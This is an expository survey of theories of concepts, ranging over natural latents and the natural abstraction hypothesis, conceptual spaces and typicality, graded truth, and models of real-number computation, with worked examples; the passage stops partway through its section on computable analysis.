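A latent variable is something a model uses to explain its observations without observing it directly. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, define which latent variables count as natural. Let *X*₁ and *X*₂ be two parts of the world and Λ a latent variable. Λ is a *natural latent* if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation.** Given Λ, the two parts are independent: P(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = P(*X*₁ | Λ) × P(*X*₂ | Λ).
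- **Redundancy.** Either part alone determines Λ: H(Λ | *X*₁) = 0 and H(Λ | *X*₂) = 0.

Here H(Λ | *X*₁) is the entropy of Λ given *X*₁, the average number of bits of uncertainty about Λ that remain for someone who knows *X*₁. In practice both conditions hold only approximately.

Suppose Alice draws random green and purple lines, and Bob copies her green lines and adds random purple lines of his own. The green lines are a natural latent of the two pictures because someone who knows them learns nothing more about Bob's picture from Alice's (mediation), and either picture shows all of them (redundancy). Half of the green lines would fail mediation, because the pictures would still have the other half in common. The green lines plus one of Alice's purple lines would fail redundancy, because Bob's picture does not show that purple line. The green lines are therefore isolated in sense (c), because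 a summary with a little less or a little more in it is not a natural latent.

Now suppose that one agent explains the two parts with Λ and another explains them with Λ′. The central theorem is that if Λ mediates and Λ′ is redundant, then Λ nearly determines Λ′:

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ I(*X*₁; *X*₂ | Λ) + H(Λ′ | *X*₁) + H(Λ′ | *X*₂).

The first term on the right is the mediation error, the number of bits that the two parts still share once Λ is known. The other two are the redundancy errors. Wentworth and Lorell prove the theorem with diagrams, while *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* gives a shorter algebraic proof. It splits the uncertainty about Λ′ that remains given Λ into the part that *X*₁ would resolve and the part that it would not. The unresolved part is at most H(Λ′ | *X*₁). The resolved part is information that *X*₁ shares with Λ′, and since *X*₂ also determines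 Λ′ to within H(Λ′ | *X*₂) bits, *X*₂ must share nearly all of this information too. But *X*₁ and *X*₂ share almost no information given Λ, so the resolved part must also be small.

If both latents are natural, the theorem applies in both directions, and each nearly determines the other. The agents may still express them differently, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. Wentworth and Lorell also prove that an agent whose latent mediates is guaranteed that every possible partner's mediating latent nearly determines its own only if its own latent is natural. The partner might use *X*₁ or *X*₂ as its latent, since either one trivially mediates. *X*₁ and *X*₂ must therefore each determine the agent's latent, which makes it redundant by definition.

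The guarantee holds only if the agents make the same predictions about *X*₁ and *X*₂, divide the world into these two parts, and use latents that mediate between them. The theorem also doesn't establish that any agent will use a natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell argue informally that a system with limited capacity that must predict one part from another will tend to do so, because it will tend to keep the smallest sufficient summary, and a natural latent is the smallest.

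Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, also from 2025, leads to a similar conclusion through a different argument. Claude Shannon's information theory deals with how to store information when all of it must be kept. Condensation is more like arranging a library so that readers can quickly find the books they need, and *Condensation and relevance* compares one of the theory's basic relations to a card catalogue. According to *Elementary condensation*, the result is roughly that any two agents who divide up the data well enough will agree on its concepts.

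### A coin with an unknown bias

Suppose someone tosses a coin 2,000 times without knowing its bias, the probability of heads. Given the bias, the tosses are independent, so the bias mediates perfectly between the first 1,000 and the second 1,000. Either half is also enough to estimate the bias approximately. For a coin near 50%, the standard error of an estimate from 1,000 tosses is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000), or about 0.016. With only three tosses, each taken as a separate part, there would be no natural latent, because a single toss gives almost no information about the bias.

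The concept "bias" is separate from similar concepts. "The bias and the result of toss 17" fails redundancy, since only one half contains toss 17. "Whether the bias is above 0.5" fails mediation, since 900 heads in the first half would still be a reason to expect about 900 in the second. The square of the bias counts as the same latent because it carries the same information. But the bias can take any value from 0 to 1, and 0.612 means something slightly different from 0.613. So the answer to question (c) is yes, and the answer to (a) is no.

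The strict definition fits this example less well than it first appears, because the exact bias still has infinite entropy after 1,000 tosses. A real number has infinitely many digits, and no finite number of tosses reveals them all. To apply the redundancy condition, we have to divide the range from 0 to 1 into intervals and ask which one contains the bias. The table gives the approximate errors if every bias is equally likely at the start. Without any latent, the two halves share about 3.9 bits.

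| Latent | Redundancy error (bits unknown after 1,000 tosses) | Mediation error (bits the halves still share) |
|---|---|---|
| Which half of the range | 0.04 | 2.9 |
| Which tenth | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Which hundredth | 2.3 | 0.01 |

Wide intervals do well on redundancy and narrow ones on mediation, but no width does well on both. More tosses make the estimate more precise and so allow narrower intervals, but the best balance between the two errors stays about the same, although the errors become a smaller share of what the halves have in common. If the coin is instead known to have a bias of either 0.3 or 0.7, a thousand tosses settle which it is with almost no chance of a mistake, and both conditions hold nearly perfectly. The theory thus allows concepts with continuous values but works best for concepts with separate ones. Wentworth and Lorell's calculation uses a two-valued summary, the median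 of each batch of 1,000 tosses (whether heads or tails came up more often). Knowing the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the median of the first. By the theorem, knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits.

A natural latent also need not correspond to a single concept. Over the patches of a gear, the natural latent includes both ω and *T*. But the pair (ω × *T*, *T*) carries the same information as (ω, *T*), so the two pairs are equivalent under the theorem, which provides no basis for preferring the speed ω to the mixture ω × *T*. A larger system can sometimes separate the variables. Wentworth's example is two gas-filled pistons that push against each other. Any chunk of gas within one piston reveals both that piston's pressure and its temperature. Across the two pistons, only the pressure has to be equal, so pressure is a natural latent by itself. Whether everyday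 concepts can be separated this cleanly depends on which systems the world contains.

### Roses and one-foot lengths

In an online discussion of whether everyday concepts are discrete, one participant took Wentworth's work to imply that an AI with a concept close enough to a human one would have the human concept itself, because there would be no other concept nearby. Another thought that some human concepts are plainly continuous, and asked where one can cut a rosebush to get a rose, since the rose doesn't begin at any particular point on the stem.

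Wentworth replied that it can be unclear whether a particular thing is a rose even when the concept of a rose is nearly unambiguous. He compared concepts to clusters in data. Suppose two species of plant have average heights of 40 and 60 centimetres, each with a standard deviation of 10, and are equally common. Nobody can tell the species of a 50-centimetre plant from its height, but measuring 10,000 plants gives both averages to within a few millimetres. A vague boundary means the answer to question (b) is "no", but the answer to (c) can still be "yes". The participant who had raised the rose example accepted the point, and added that different observers could consistently draw the line in different places without harm.

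The same participant then asked whether some concepts belong to continuous families, and gave "one foot long" as an example. This is a better counterexample than the rose. "One foot long" lies between "0.99 feet long" and "1.01 feet long", and most things in nature do not cluster at any of these lengths. A defender of the hypothesis could say that the natural concept is length and "one foot" is just one of its values. That seems right, but people have the concept "one foot long", so at least some human concepts are not natural latents of the physical world.

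Human activity can also create clusters. Many rulers are twelve inches long, so an observer of human workshops would have good reason to single out that length. Wentworth gives the similar example of minivans and pickup trucks, which form two clusters. Manufacturers could merge them by building enough vehicles in between, but nobody can merge them just by looking at the data differently. He thinks laws are also natural abstractions, because many people, police officers and courts act on the same ones.

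### Objections to the hypothesis

The 2023 reviewers pointed out that the theorems of the time often described infinite limits, whereas useful concepts apply at moderate distances. Information about a gear's speed matters to someone standing a few feet away, but noise would erase it long before it reached another galaxy. The theorems did not settle whether the levels of abstraction between these extremes are clearly separate or shade into one another. This objection bears directly on (c), because concepts could be isolated in the limit and still form continuous families at every distance that matters to a learner.

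Wentworth agreed that finite cases were the right target, and the 2025 theorem has explicit error terms, but approximation has remained difficult. In August 2025 Wentworth and Lorell published a related proof about rebuilding a latent from one part of the data, and Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found a mistake in it. *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (Lorell, 2025) proves a version that uses a different measure of error, with the rebuilt latent's errors at most five times the sum of the original ones. Lorell left open which measure the theory should use in general.

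Another objection is that whether the parts of a system share information depends on how the system is divided. If two particles are always on the same side of a line, their positions share information. But a physicist could also describe the system by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles, and in the reviewers' example these two numbers share no information. Wentworth answered that physical influences are local, so one way of dividing the world into parts is strongly preferred. The reviewers remained sceptical, since physicists use the centre of mass all the time. The 2025 theorem does not resolve the dispute, because it assumes that the agents have already agreed on the parts.

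Learners may not even have the same observations. *Abstractions are not Natural* argues that for any abstraction, one could build an observer whose senses prevent it from forming that abstraction. A system that can't detect colour, for example, will not form the concept "blue". This limits the hypothesis but doesn't refute it, since the theorem applies only to agents that predict the same observations. Which concepts are natural therefore depends on the observer's senses as well as on the world.

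Redundancy may also be the wrong property for many concepts. No single atom of a dog is enough to tell that it belongs to a dog, and one reader asked how the theory could handle information that exists only in the arrangement of many parts. Wentworth called this an active topic of research. He wants a condition such as being able to recognize the dog from most random samples of 2% of its atoms, but the obvious version fails because information can be encoded so that it is recoverable from 2% of the parts but not from any smaller sample.

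Another reader thought that abstractions matter more for action than for prediction. Many different sounds count as the word "stop", but the word is useful because people respond to it. Wentworth's interview with AXRP contains a partial answer, which is that an agent can change something far away only through information that persists over the distance, so the same abstractions should matter for action and prediction. That covers influence over a distance, but it does not explain why agents with different goals would need the same summaries.

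*Take 5*, by Charlie Steiner, points out that a neural network that has found one way to solve a problem has little incentive to find a second, so two networks could settle on different abstractions from the same world. Steiner had also argued that there are too many natural abstractions. *Contra Steiner on Too Many Natural Abstractions* replies that some are more natural than others, depending on how strongly efficient learning algorithms favour them. This makes the large number less of a problem, but a scale of naturalness has no obvious place to end the list of concepts.

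### Evidence from trained networks

The reviewers' main complaint about evidence was that nobody had run a major experiment almost two years after Wentworth announced a project to test the hypothesis. Wentworth replied that he had run some fairly simple checks on networks trained to read handwritten digits, and was trying to find the right theory quickly rather than produce a defensible proof. The research effort is still small, with between one and ten full-time researchers according to Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*.

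Most of the relevant evidence comes from people who compared networks for other reasons. Researchers at MIT proposed in 2024 that the internal representations of different models become more alike as the models become more capable, and Wentworth and Lorell cite this work in support of convergence. A team at the Swiss university EPFL re-examined the proposal for a 2026 conference paper. EPFL's *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* reports that the team investigated what the similarity scores behind the proposal meant and found a more complex picture. Models of molecules provide evidence more favourable to convergence. Networks trained on text strings, graphs and three-dimensional structures represent small molecules in highly similar ways, and some of them become more similar as their predictions improve. However, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda found in 2023 that networks trained to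 combine the elements of a mathematical group, such as the rotations of a cube, learned different representations even with the same architecture and the same order of training data.

Mixed results like these fit a weaker hypothesis. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026) compares shared concepts to the similar body shapes that sharks, dolphins and the extinct ichthyosaurs evolved separately under similar pressures. On this view, convergence is real and useful, but a change in architecture or training could undo it.

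Even perfect convergence would leave question (c) open. Two networks might agree because only one concept was available, or because similar training led them to the same point in a continuous family. An experimenter could test this by changing the training data in small steps and tracking a single concept. An isolated concept should stay nearly the same and then change abruptly into another, while a member of a continuous family should shift a little with every step. The comparisons above measured how similar finished networks are, so they can't distinguish the two cases.

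## How categories form and blend in a continuous concept space

If a concept can change a little whenever its training data change, it must lie in a space where it can move by small amounts. Peter Gärdenfors, a Swedish cognitive scientist, has developed a theory of such spaces since around 1990. In this theory a concept is a region, and a region can grow, shrink or shift by any amount, so the answer to question (c) is no. The theory is attractive mainly because it explains why people find some members of a category more typical than others, which neither a definition nor a bare symbol does.

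### Concepts as regions

In *Conceptual Spaces as a Framework for Knowledge Representation*, Gärdenfors (2004) builds a *conceptual space* out of quality dimensions such as temperature, weight, brightness and pitch. An object is a point with one coordinate for each dimension, and the distance between two points measures how dissimilar the objects are. Each dimension has its own geometry. Weights start at zero and have no upper limit, while hues form a circle. A few dimensions are discrete. Biological species, for instance, are nodes of a family tree, and the distance between two species is the length of the path between them.

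People are probably born with some dimensions and learn others. Small children confuse the volume of a liquid with its height in the glass, and they don't treat the two as separate until they are about five. Newton added a dimension to physics when he distinguished mass from weight.

Gärdenfors's central claim is that a natural concept, the kind that simple words usually express, is a *convex* region. A region is convex if it contains every point between any two of its points. If two shades count as red, every shade between them should too. Languages divide up the colours differently, but Gärdenfors conjectures that they all divide them into convex regions. Vowels also support the claim. In 1961 Grant Fairbanks and Patti Grubb plotted American vowels by their two lowest resonant frequencies, and the sounds that listeners recognized as each vowel formed a convex area. By contrast, Nelson Goodman's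 artificial word "grue" does not correspond to a convex region. It applies to things examined before a certain date if they are green and to all other things if they are blue.

Colours and vowels are favourable cases because researchers already know the relevant dimensions. There is no agreed list for a concept such as "bird", and Gärdenfors considers this the main obstacle to applying the theory. The choice of scale also matters, because rescaling an axis nonlinearly can make a convex region non-convex. Fairbanks and Grubb's vowel areas are convex on logarithmic scales. The convexity claim can therefore be tested only if someone fixes the dimensions first, for example by asking people to judge how similar things are.

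Convexity also depends on how one measures distance. If distances along two dimensions are added, as for a taxi on a grid of streets, every point in the upright rectangle with two points at opposite corners counts as "between" them, and only upright rectangles are convex. *A Thorough Formalization of Conceptual Spaces* (2017) illustrates the problem with the concepts "child" and "adult". Older children are usually taller, so "child" is a slanting band on a chart of age and height, and a rectangle around it would include six-year-olds as tall as teenagers. *Formalized Conceptual Spaces with a Geometric Representation of Correlations* (2018) therefore uses a weaker condition, which requires a region to have a centre such that every point between the centre and any member is also in the region.

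Even where convexity applies, it rules out few candidate concepts. Any interval of lengths is convex, including "between 0.99 and 1.01 feet", so the criterion does not exclude the continuous families of concepts that count against the natural abstraction hypothesis. Gärdenfors accepts that convexity may be necessary but not sufficient for a natural concept.

### Dividing the space by nearest prototype

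A category's most typical point is its *prototype*, and a set of prototypes is enough to generate the regions. The rule is to assign every point to the nearest prototype. Let *p* and *q* be two prototypes and *x* any point. With ordinary distances, *x* is nearer to *p* if

|*x* − *p*|² < |*x* − *q*|².

Multiplying out both sides cancels |*x*|² and leaves 2*x*·(*q* − *p*) < |*q*|² − |*p*|². This inequality holds for every point on one side of a flat boundary halfway between *p* and *q*. With more prototypes, each region is the overlap of several such half-spaces, and an overlap of convex regions is convex. Together, the regions form a Voronoi tessellation.

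A learner that uses this rule needs to store only one point per category. Moving a prototype slightly shifts the boundary only slightly. With prototypes at 0 and 1 on a line, the boundary is at 0.5, and moving the second prototype to 1.02 shifts it to 0.51.

Gärdenfors starts either from convex regions or from prototypes. *The Extreme Points of Fusions* (2024) assumes neither, and derives convex categories as the optimal way to classify information in its mathematical setting. The location of a prototype can depend on which of Gärdenfors's starting points is used. *Conceptual Spaces for Cognitive Architectures* (2017) places the prototype at the geometric centre of its region. But on a scale from 0 to 1 with a prototype at each end, the region around the prototype at 0 runs from 0 to 0.5, so its centre is 0.25.

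### Typical members and borderline cases

Conceptual spaces compete with a much older theory, which *What Machine Learning Tells Us About the Mathematical Structure of Concepts* (Otsuka, 2024) traces to Aristotle. In this theory, a concept is a definition, a set of conditions that all members meet and nothing else does, so all members have equal status. But in the 1970s the psychologist Eleanor Rosch showed that people judge a robin to be a better example of a bird than a penguin, and a desk chair a better example of a chair than a beanbag. They also classify atypical members more slowly and less reliably, for instance when deciding whether an eel is a fish.

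These results are easy to explain if a concept is a region, because some points are closer to the prototype than others. They are weaker evidence about boundaries, because typicality can vary within a category whose boundary is sharp. Piantadosi, Muller and colleagues (2024) point out in *Why concepts are (probably) vectors* that people show typicality effects even for "even number", which has an exact definition.

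Hampton (2007), in *Typicality, Graded Membership, and Vagueness*, examines how an item's typicality relates to its degree of membership in a category, which runs from 0 for clear non-members to 1 for clear members. The psychologists Daniel Osherson and Edward Smith had argued in 1997 that typicality and membership must have different sources. A robin and a penguin are both clearly birds, so their membership is 1, but the robin is more typical. Typicality may also have no upper limit, because for any bully there could be a worse one, who would be a more typical bully.

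Hampton replies that one underlying quantity can produce both typicality and membership. On a piano, the two highest notes are equally clear members of the category "high note", although one is higher than the other. People still judge which notes are high by pitch alone. In Hampton's threshold model, typicality keeps rising with similarity to the prototype, while membership rises only in a borderline zone. Suppose similarity to the bird prototype runs from 0 to 10 and the borderline zone from 4 to 6. One of Hampton's formulas then gives a membership of 0 up to 4, 0.125 at 4.5, 0.5 at 5, 0.875 at 5.5, and 1 from 6 upwards. A penguin at 7 and a robin at 9 are both fully birds, though the robin is more typical.

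The model fits Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg's 1978 data on 482 items in 17 categories. When Hampton plotted the share of people who accepted an item as a member against its average typicality rating, the points followed an S-shaped curve. That share is only an indirect measure of membership. If 60% of people call chess a sport, everyone may be unsure, or 60% may firmly believe it and 40% firmly deny it. McCloskey and Glucksberg asked the same people again a few weeks later. Many had changed their minds, most often about borderline items, but each person's two answers differed less than different people's answers did, so the splits reflect both individual uncertainty and stable disagreement between people.

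### From blended to nearly sharp categories

The nearest-prototype rule has no borderline zone. With prototypes at 0 and 1, it assigns an item at 0.45 wholly to the first category, exactly as it does an item at 0. A graded rule can use the same prototypes. Let *d*₁ and *d*₂ be the item's distances from them. Its membership in the first category is

*m* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*d*₂² − *d*₁²)/τ)),

which is the logistic function of the difference in squared distance divided by a number τ, the temperature. For the item at 0.45, the squared distances are 0.2025 and 0.3025, and the difference is 0.1. At a temperature of 0.1 the logistic function receives 1 and gives 73%. At 0.01 it receives 10 and gives more than 99.9%.

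| Position of the item | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.1 | Temperature 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 60% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 0.45 | 52% | 73% | over 99.9% |
| 0.49 | 50% | 55% | 88% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Membership falls from 90% to 10% over a distance of about 2.2 times the temperature, so the blended zone is 0.22 wide at a temperature of 0.1 and 0.022 wide at 0.01. The space and the prototypes are the same in every column, so one continuous space can hold blended categories or nearly sharp ones. Sharp sorting is therefore poor evidence that the underlying space is discrete. Language models use a many-option version of the same function to turn scores into token probabilities, and lowering its temperature makes the choice of token more predictable.

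*Formalising and Learning a Quantum Model of Concepts* (2023) applies convexity to graded concepts by requiring that, for any degree of fit, the points that fit the concept at least that well form a convex region. The rule above meets this condition.

The figure of 73% can also be a probability. If two equally common species are normally distributed around averages of 0 and 1, both with standard deviation σ, the same formula with τ = 2σ² gives the probability that an individual at 0.45 belongs to the first species. This is about 73% when σ is 0.22. Here the individual belongs entirely to one species or the other, and the probability reflects an observer's uncertainty about which. The formula alone therefore doesn't show whether an item is partly in a category or probably in it.

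### The case that concepts are vectors

A conceptual space usually has a few dimensions, each with a meaning, while an activation vector can have thousands. In *Symbolic, Conceptual and Subconceptual Representations*, Gärdenfors regards a conceptual space as what remains after a network has filtered the noise and redundancy out of such vectors. He places it between the network and a system of symbols. Researchers have since looked for conceptual regions and curves inside trained networks.

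Piantadosi and colleagues drop the requirement that each dimension have a meaning. They argue that concepts, from "accordion" to "items you'd take from your home in a fire", are points in a space with perhaps thousands or millions of dimensions. In their view, a vector gets its meaning only from its distances and angles to other vectors and from its role in computations, much as "postage stamp" gets its meaning from its connections with letters, delivery and payment.

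The psychologist Roger Shepard developed ways to turn people's similarity judgments into maps. Given only numerical ratings of how alike pairs of colours look, his method places the colours in a circle. Networks that learn word vectors by predicting text also place words at distances that match human judgments. For example, the vector for "robin" can be closer to the vector for "bird" than the vector for "penguin" is.

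Relations can correspond to directions in the space. One can complete the analogy "car is to cars as apple is to what?" by computing apple + (cars − car). If "car" were at (1, 0), "cars" at (1, 1) and "apple" at (3, 0), the answer would be (3, 1), and the nearest word should be "apples". Real word vectors follow this pattern only roughly, and Piantadosi and colleagues acknowledge that other geometric comparisons fit human analogies better. Their argument requires only that some computation on vectors can capture relations.

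Piantadosi and colleagues suggest that vectors can help produce definitions, even though definitions might seem to need language inside the head. Words, phrases and sentences can all map into the same space, and researchers have built systems that write a definition from a word's vector or find the vector that fits a definition. A shared space would also explain how people can form a concept on the spot, such as "things to give someone who has just published a book", and immediately judge some gifts more typical than others.

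This is a strong case that vectors can do what psychologists want concepts to do. It does not settle whether concepts are discrete or continuous, because Piantadosi and colleagues also favour vectors for their ability to encode trees, logic and entire programming languages. Smolensky's plane of flags is a vector space too, and its concepts are isolated. Representing similarity and encoding symbols can also require conflicting arrangements of vectors. Many schemes for encoding symbols give each one a random vector, which in a high-dimensional space lies almost at right angles to all the others. That keeps the symbols from being confused, but it makes "cat" no closer to "dog" than to "carburetor". Piantadosi and colleagues suggest that each task might use its own projection of a shared vector, so that some projections preserve similarity and others keep concepts apart, but they leave the details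 to future work.

### Degrees of truth

If membership in a category comes in degrees, the truth of a sentence such as "this box is large" may too. Ngo argues for this conclusion and against the view that ideal reasoning assigns probabilities to propositions that are each simply true or false. This is consistent with Ngo's error-correction argument for discrete encoding, because that argument concerns whether concepts are isolated, while degrees of truth concern whether their boundaries are sharp.

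Vague words are only one of his reasons. "The shop is 500 metres away" may be true as an approximation but false to the nearest metre. "There is water in the fridge" is true in one sense if the fridge contains an aubergine, whose cells contain water, but not in the sense that matters to a thirsty person. Some sentences, such as Noam Chomsky's "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", hardly mean enough to be false.

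Ngo is more interested in whole models than in single sentences. It is mostly true that the Earth is a sphere, and every point on a sphere's surface is the same distance from its centre. Together these imply, falsely, that the Earth has no mountains. Ngo concludes that we should judge how close a whole model comes to the truth. Newton's mechanics is closer than Aristotle's, and general relativity is closer still, although it conflicts with quantum mechanics and so cannot be exactly right. Ngo does not claim to know what would make a statement 70% true instead of 60% true, and he does not propose adopting any existing logic of degrees wholesale.

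One critic replied that Ngo's examples involve several different quantities, none of which is a degree of truth. "Large" has many interpretations, and a single number discards the interesting information about which one the speaker has in mind. The error in "500 metres away" is a distance, measured in metres. A blurred category is a cluster in data, and standard statistics can give the probability that an item belongs to it, as in the example of the two species.

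Ngo answered with the example of a friend who says that humanity will be extinct in 100 years. If the friend never considered whether "extinct" includes people who have become a different species through genetic engineering, or who have been frozen and await revival, there may be no intended meaning to discover. Similarly, in the shop example, an error of 10 kilometres is clearly too much and one of 1 metre is clearly acceptable, but the speaker may have no exact limit in mind. The critic accepted that someone who knew every physical fact could still be uncertain about a meaning, but held that probabilities could represent this uncertainty. This brings the two positions close together, because a probability that no possible discovery could move to 0 or 1 serves much the same purpose as a degree of truth.

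The philosopher Timothy Williamson avoids this difficulty by holding that a man becomes tall at an exact height, but that we do not know what it is. Hampton objects that nobody can explain how the word "tall" became attached to that height, or whether Scots and New Zealanders would have the same one. People's own explanations give Hampton some support. In a 2004 study, Hampton asked people who had called an item an intermediate case to choose a reason. They chose ignorance about a third of the time. The other two thirds of their choices concerned interpretation, and divided evenly between ambiguous words and doubt about whether a broad or a narrow sense was intended.

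Clusters also leave some problems unsolved. They depend on which features one measures, and a statistician who chooses the features that yield the usual categories has copied those categories from people. Another participant pointed out that someone can be almost certain that an item belongs to a cluster and still need its distance from the centre to predict its other features. A probability of membership leaves out that distance, which is roughly what Rosch measured as typicality.

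Self-referential sentences give another reason to accept intermediate truth-values, one that doesn't depend on vague words. "This sentence is false" cannot consistently be true or false, but it can have the value ½ if "false" turns a value *v* into 1 − *v*. Adding only ½ is not enough, because "this sentence is either false or half true" has no consistent value among the three. If all values from 0 to 1 are allowed, such a sentence has at least one consistent value as long as the value of what it says is a continuous function of its own truth-value. This is because any continuous function from this interval to itself leaves some point unchanged. However, requiring continuity means that no sentence can sharply separate complete truth from values very close to it.

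### Why graded membership combines badly

Degrees of truth and probabilities differ most clearly when sentences are combined. In fuzzy logic, which Lotfi Zadeh introduced in 1965, "not A" has the value 1 minus the value of A, "A and B" has the smaller of the two values, and "A or B" has the larger. Osherson and Smith criticized these rules in 1981. If "John is tall" has the value 0.5, "John is not tall" also has the value 0.5, and so does "John is tall and not tall", which should be plainly false. If James is exactly as tall as John, "John is tall and James is not" also has the value 0.5.

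No formula for "and" that uses only the values of the two parts can give the right result in every case. If "tall" and "not tall" both have the value 0.5, then "tall and tall" should have the value 0.5 and "tall and not tall" should have the value 0, but the formula would have the same inputs for both. Probability theory does not calculate the probability of "A and B" from the probabilities of A and B alone, and it gives "A and not A" a probability of 0 whatever the probability of A. This is an advantage for those who treat vagueness as uncertainty.

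Typicality raises a similar problem. A goldfish is not a very typical pet or fish, but it is an excellent example of a pet fish. If its typicality as a pet fish could be no higher than the lower of its typicality as a pet and as a fish, it could not be a better example of the combination than of both parts. The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore concluded in 1996 that concepts cannot be prototypes, because the meaning of a thought has to depend on the meanings of its parts.

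In 1995 the semanticists Hans Kamp and Barbara Partee proposed a repair that considers every permissible way of making a vague word precise. Suppose the cut-off for "tall" could lie anywhere from 170 to 180 centimetres. A man of 172 centimetres is tall under a fifth of the possible cut-offs, so his degree of membership is 0.2. Under every cut-off, "tall and not tall" is false of him and "tall or not tall" is true, as in standard logic. But a robin and a penguin are both birds however the word is made precise, so Kamp and Partee concluded that typicality needs a separate explanation.

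Hampton thinks this account still depends on similarity, which it was meant to avoid. The order of borderline cases is obvious for height, but for "fruit" the only plausible explanation of why people accept tomatoes and avocados more readily than pumpkins and olives is similarity to a prototype. The account also replaces one vague boundary with two, because both edges of the borderline zone are vague.

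Hampton instead offers a psychological version. A person's idea of the item, idea of the category and threshold all vary from one occasion to the next, but each is fixed during a single act of categorization. An item can't be above and below the same threshold at once, so "tall and not tall" is false on every occasion, even though "tall" is true on only some of them. Each judgment then resembles the mechanical thermostat, which switches at a definite point that its owner can move. Variation between occasions does not explain why someone can feel, on a single occasion, that a case is borderline. Hampton attributes that feeling to people's beliefs about how others use the word and how their own use varies.

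Hampton also questions whether people's concepts follow the logic that prototypes fail to match. In one experiment, nobody classified a mushroom as a fruit and 60% classified it as a vegetable, but everyone classified it as a "fruit or vegetable". If people had applied the logical "or", only 60% would have done so. In another, separate groups judged whether things such as tents and phone boxes were buildings, dwellings, "buildings that are dwellings" or "buildings that are not dwellings". People accepted items in the combined categories more often than the answers about the simple categories logically allowed. People can also make sense of "a dwelling that is not a dwelling", which could be an office where somebody secretly sleeps or a house that has never had an occupant.

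These results considerably weaken the objection as an argument about human psychology, because a theory of people's concepts should reproduce their errors. They weaken it less for a system that has to reason correctly. Such a system can use graded categories, but it needs something other than fuzzy logic to combine them.

Hampton proposes that people interpret "pet fish" by merging two lists of attributes and settling the conflicts one at a time. The typical pet is warm and furry and lives in a house, while the typical fish is cold and slimy and lives in the sea. A pet fish lives in a house but is cold and slimy. The midpoint between the two prototypes would average these attributes and so describe the wrong animal. A system with a continuous space therefore has to do more than blend positions. It has to keep habitat separate from body temperature and choose a value for each. It also has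 to record which concept modifies the other, because "fish food" and "food fish" have the same midpoint.

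## What theories of computation over the real numbers offer

A system that represents concepts such as "pet" and "fish" as vectors has to combine them by operating on numbers. Turing's theory establishes which operations on symbols are possible and how much time and memory they need. Some researchers think no comparable theory exists for continuous quantities. Jaeger (2026), in *From materials to maths*, describes a "painful absence of a unifying formal theory" for neuromorphic computing, which uses hardware modelled on the brain. In another abstract, *Will it take another 2300 years until we really know what ‘computing’ means?*, Jaeger contrasts this with digital computing, whose theory has roots in 2,300 years of philosophy and now has a standard textbook form. The essay *Paradigms for computation* makes the milder claim that computation with real numbers "seems to be less developed to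 this day". One commenter on the essay thinks we lack a theory suited to GPUs, the chips that run most neural networks.

Jaeger's complaint is about the lack of a unifying theory. Several separate theories of computation over the real numbers exist, one of them dating from 1941, five years after the Turing machine. They differ over how a machine receives a number. A machine can take in a symbol in one step, but a number such as π has infinitely many digits, so each theory has to specify whether the machine receives all of them at once, a few at a time, or as a physical quantity.

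### Exact arithmetic in one step

Lenore Blum, Michael Shub and Stephen Smale proposed the first option in 1989. A *Blum-Shub-Smale machine* has registers that each hold one real number exactly. In one step it can add, subtract, multiply or divide two numbers, or compare a number with 0 and choose its next instruction accordingly. Its program may contain fixed real constants. To find out whether *x*² + *bx* + *c* = 0 has a real solution, the machine computes *b*² − 4*c* and checks whether the result is at least 0. This takes a few steps, however many digits *b* and *c* have. The machine can decide whether a given number *x* equals 0 in one step.

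*A Survey on Analog Models of Computation* (Bournez and Pouly, 2018) notes that researchers usually treat the model as a mathematical tool, not as a realistic description of analog machines. The model has its own versions of P, the class of problems an algorithm can solve quickly, and NP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions an algorithm can check quickly. Deciding whether a given polynomial has a real zero is among the hardest problems in the real-number version of NP.

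The machine can't compute the exponential function e^*x* exactly. It does a finite amount of arithmetic along any one path through its program, so its output on that path is a ratio of two polynomials in *x*. Any such ratio equals e^*x* at only finitely many points. A program has only countably many paths (one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on), so all the paths together give the right answer at only countably many points. There are uncountably many real numbers, so the machine fails for nearly all of them.

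Exact comparison gives the machine access to every digit of a number. To read the binary digits of a number *x* between 0 and 1, it repeatedly doubles *x*, records a 1 if the result is at least 1 and a 0 otherwise, and subtracts 1 after recording a 1. Starting from 0.625, it gets 1.25, then 0.5, then 1, so the digits are 1, 0 and 1. A program could therefore contain a constant whose *n*th digit records whether the *n*th Turing machine halts. The constant would already contain the answers, so the machine could solve the halting problem, which no Turing machine can do, by reading digits.

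### Reading a number digit by digit

*Computable analysis*, which grew out of Turing's work on computable numbers, uses a Turing machine that reads only approximations of *x*. As these approximations improve, the machine writes better approximations of the answer. A function is computable if the machine can reach any requested precision after reading only finitely many digits of the input.

The exponential function is computable in this sense. For *x* between 0 and 1, the sum 1 + *x* + *x*²/2 + … + *x*⁶/720 is within 0.00054 of e^*x*. Cutting *x* off after four decimal places changes e^*x* by less than 0.0003. Four digits of *x* are therefore enough to find e^*x* to within 0.001, and a machine can get a more accurate answer by reading more digits and adding more terms.

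However, the machine cannot decide whether *x* equals 0. If it answers yes after reading a thousand zeros past the decimal point, it will also answer yes, wrongly, for a number whose next digit is 1. It can confirm only that a number differs from 0, by reading until it finds a nonzero digit.

Ordinary decimals cause a similar problem even for multiplication by 3. If the input begins 0.3333, the product may be slightly below or slightly above 1, so the machine can't safely write the first digit of the answer. Computable analysis avoids this by using approximations with overlapping ranges, so that a number slightly below or above 1 can be described as "between 0.9 and 1.1".

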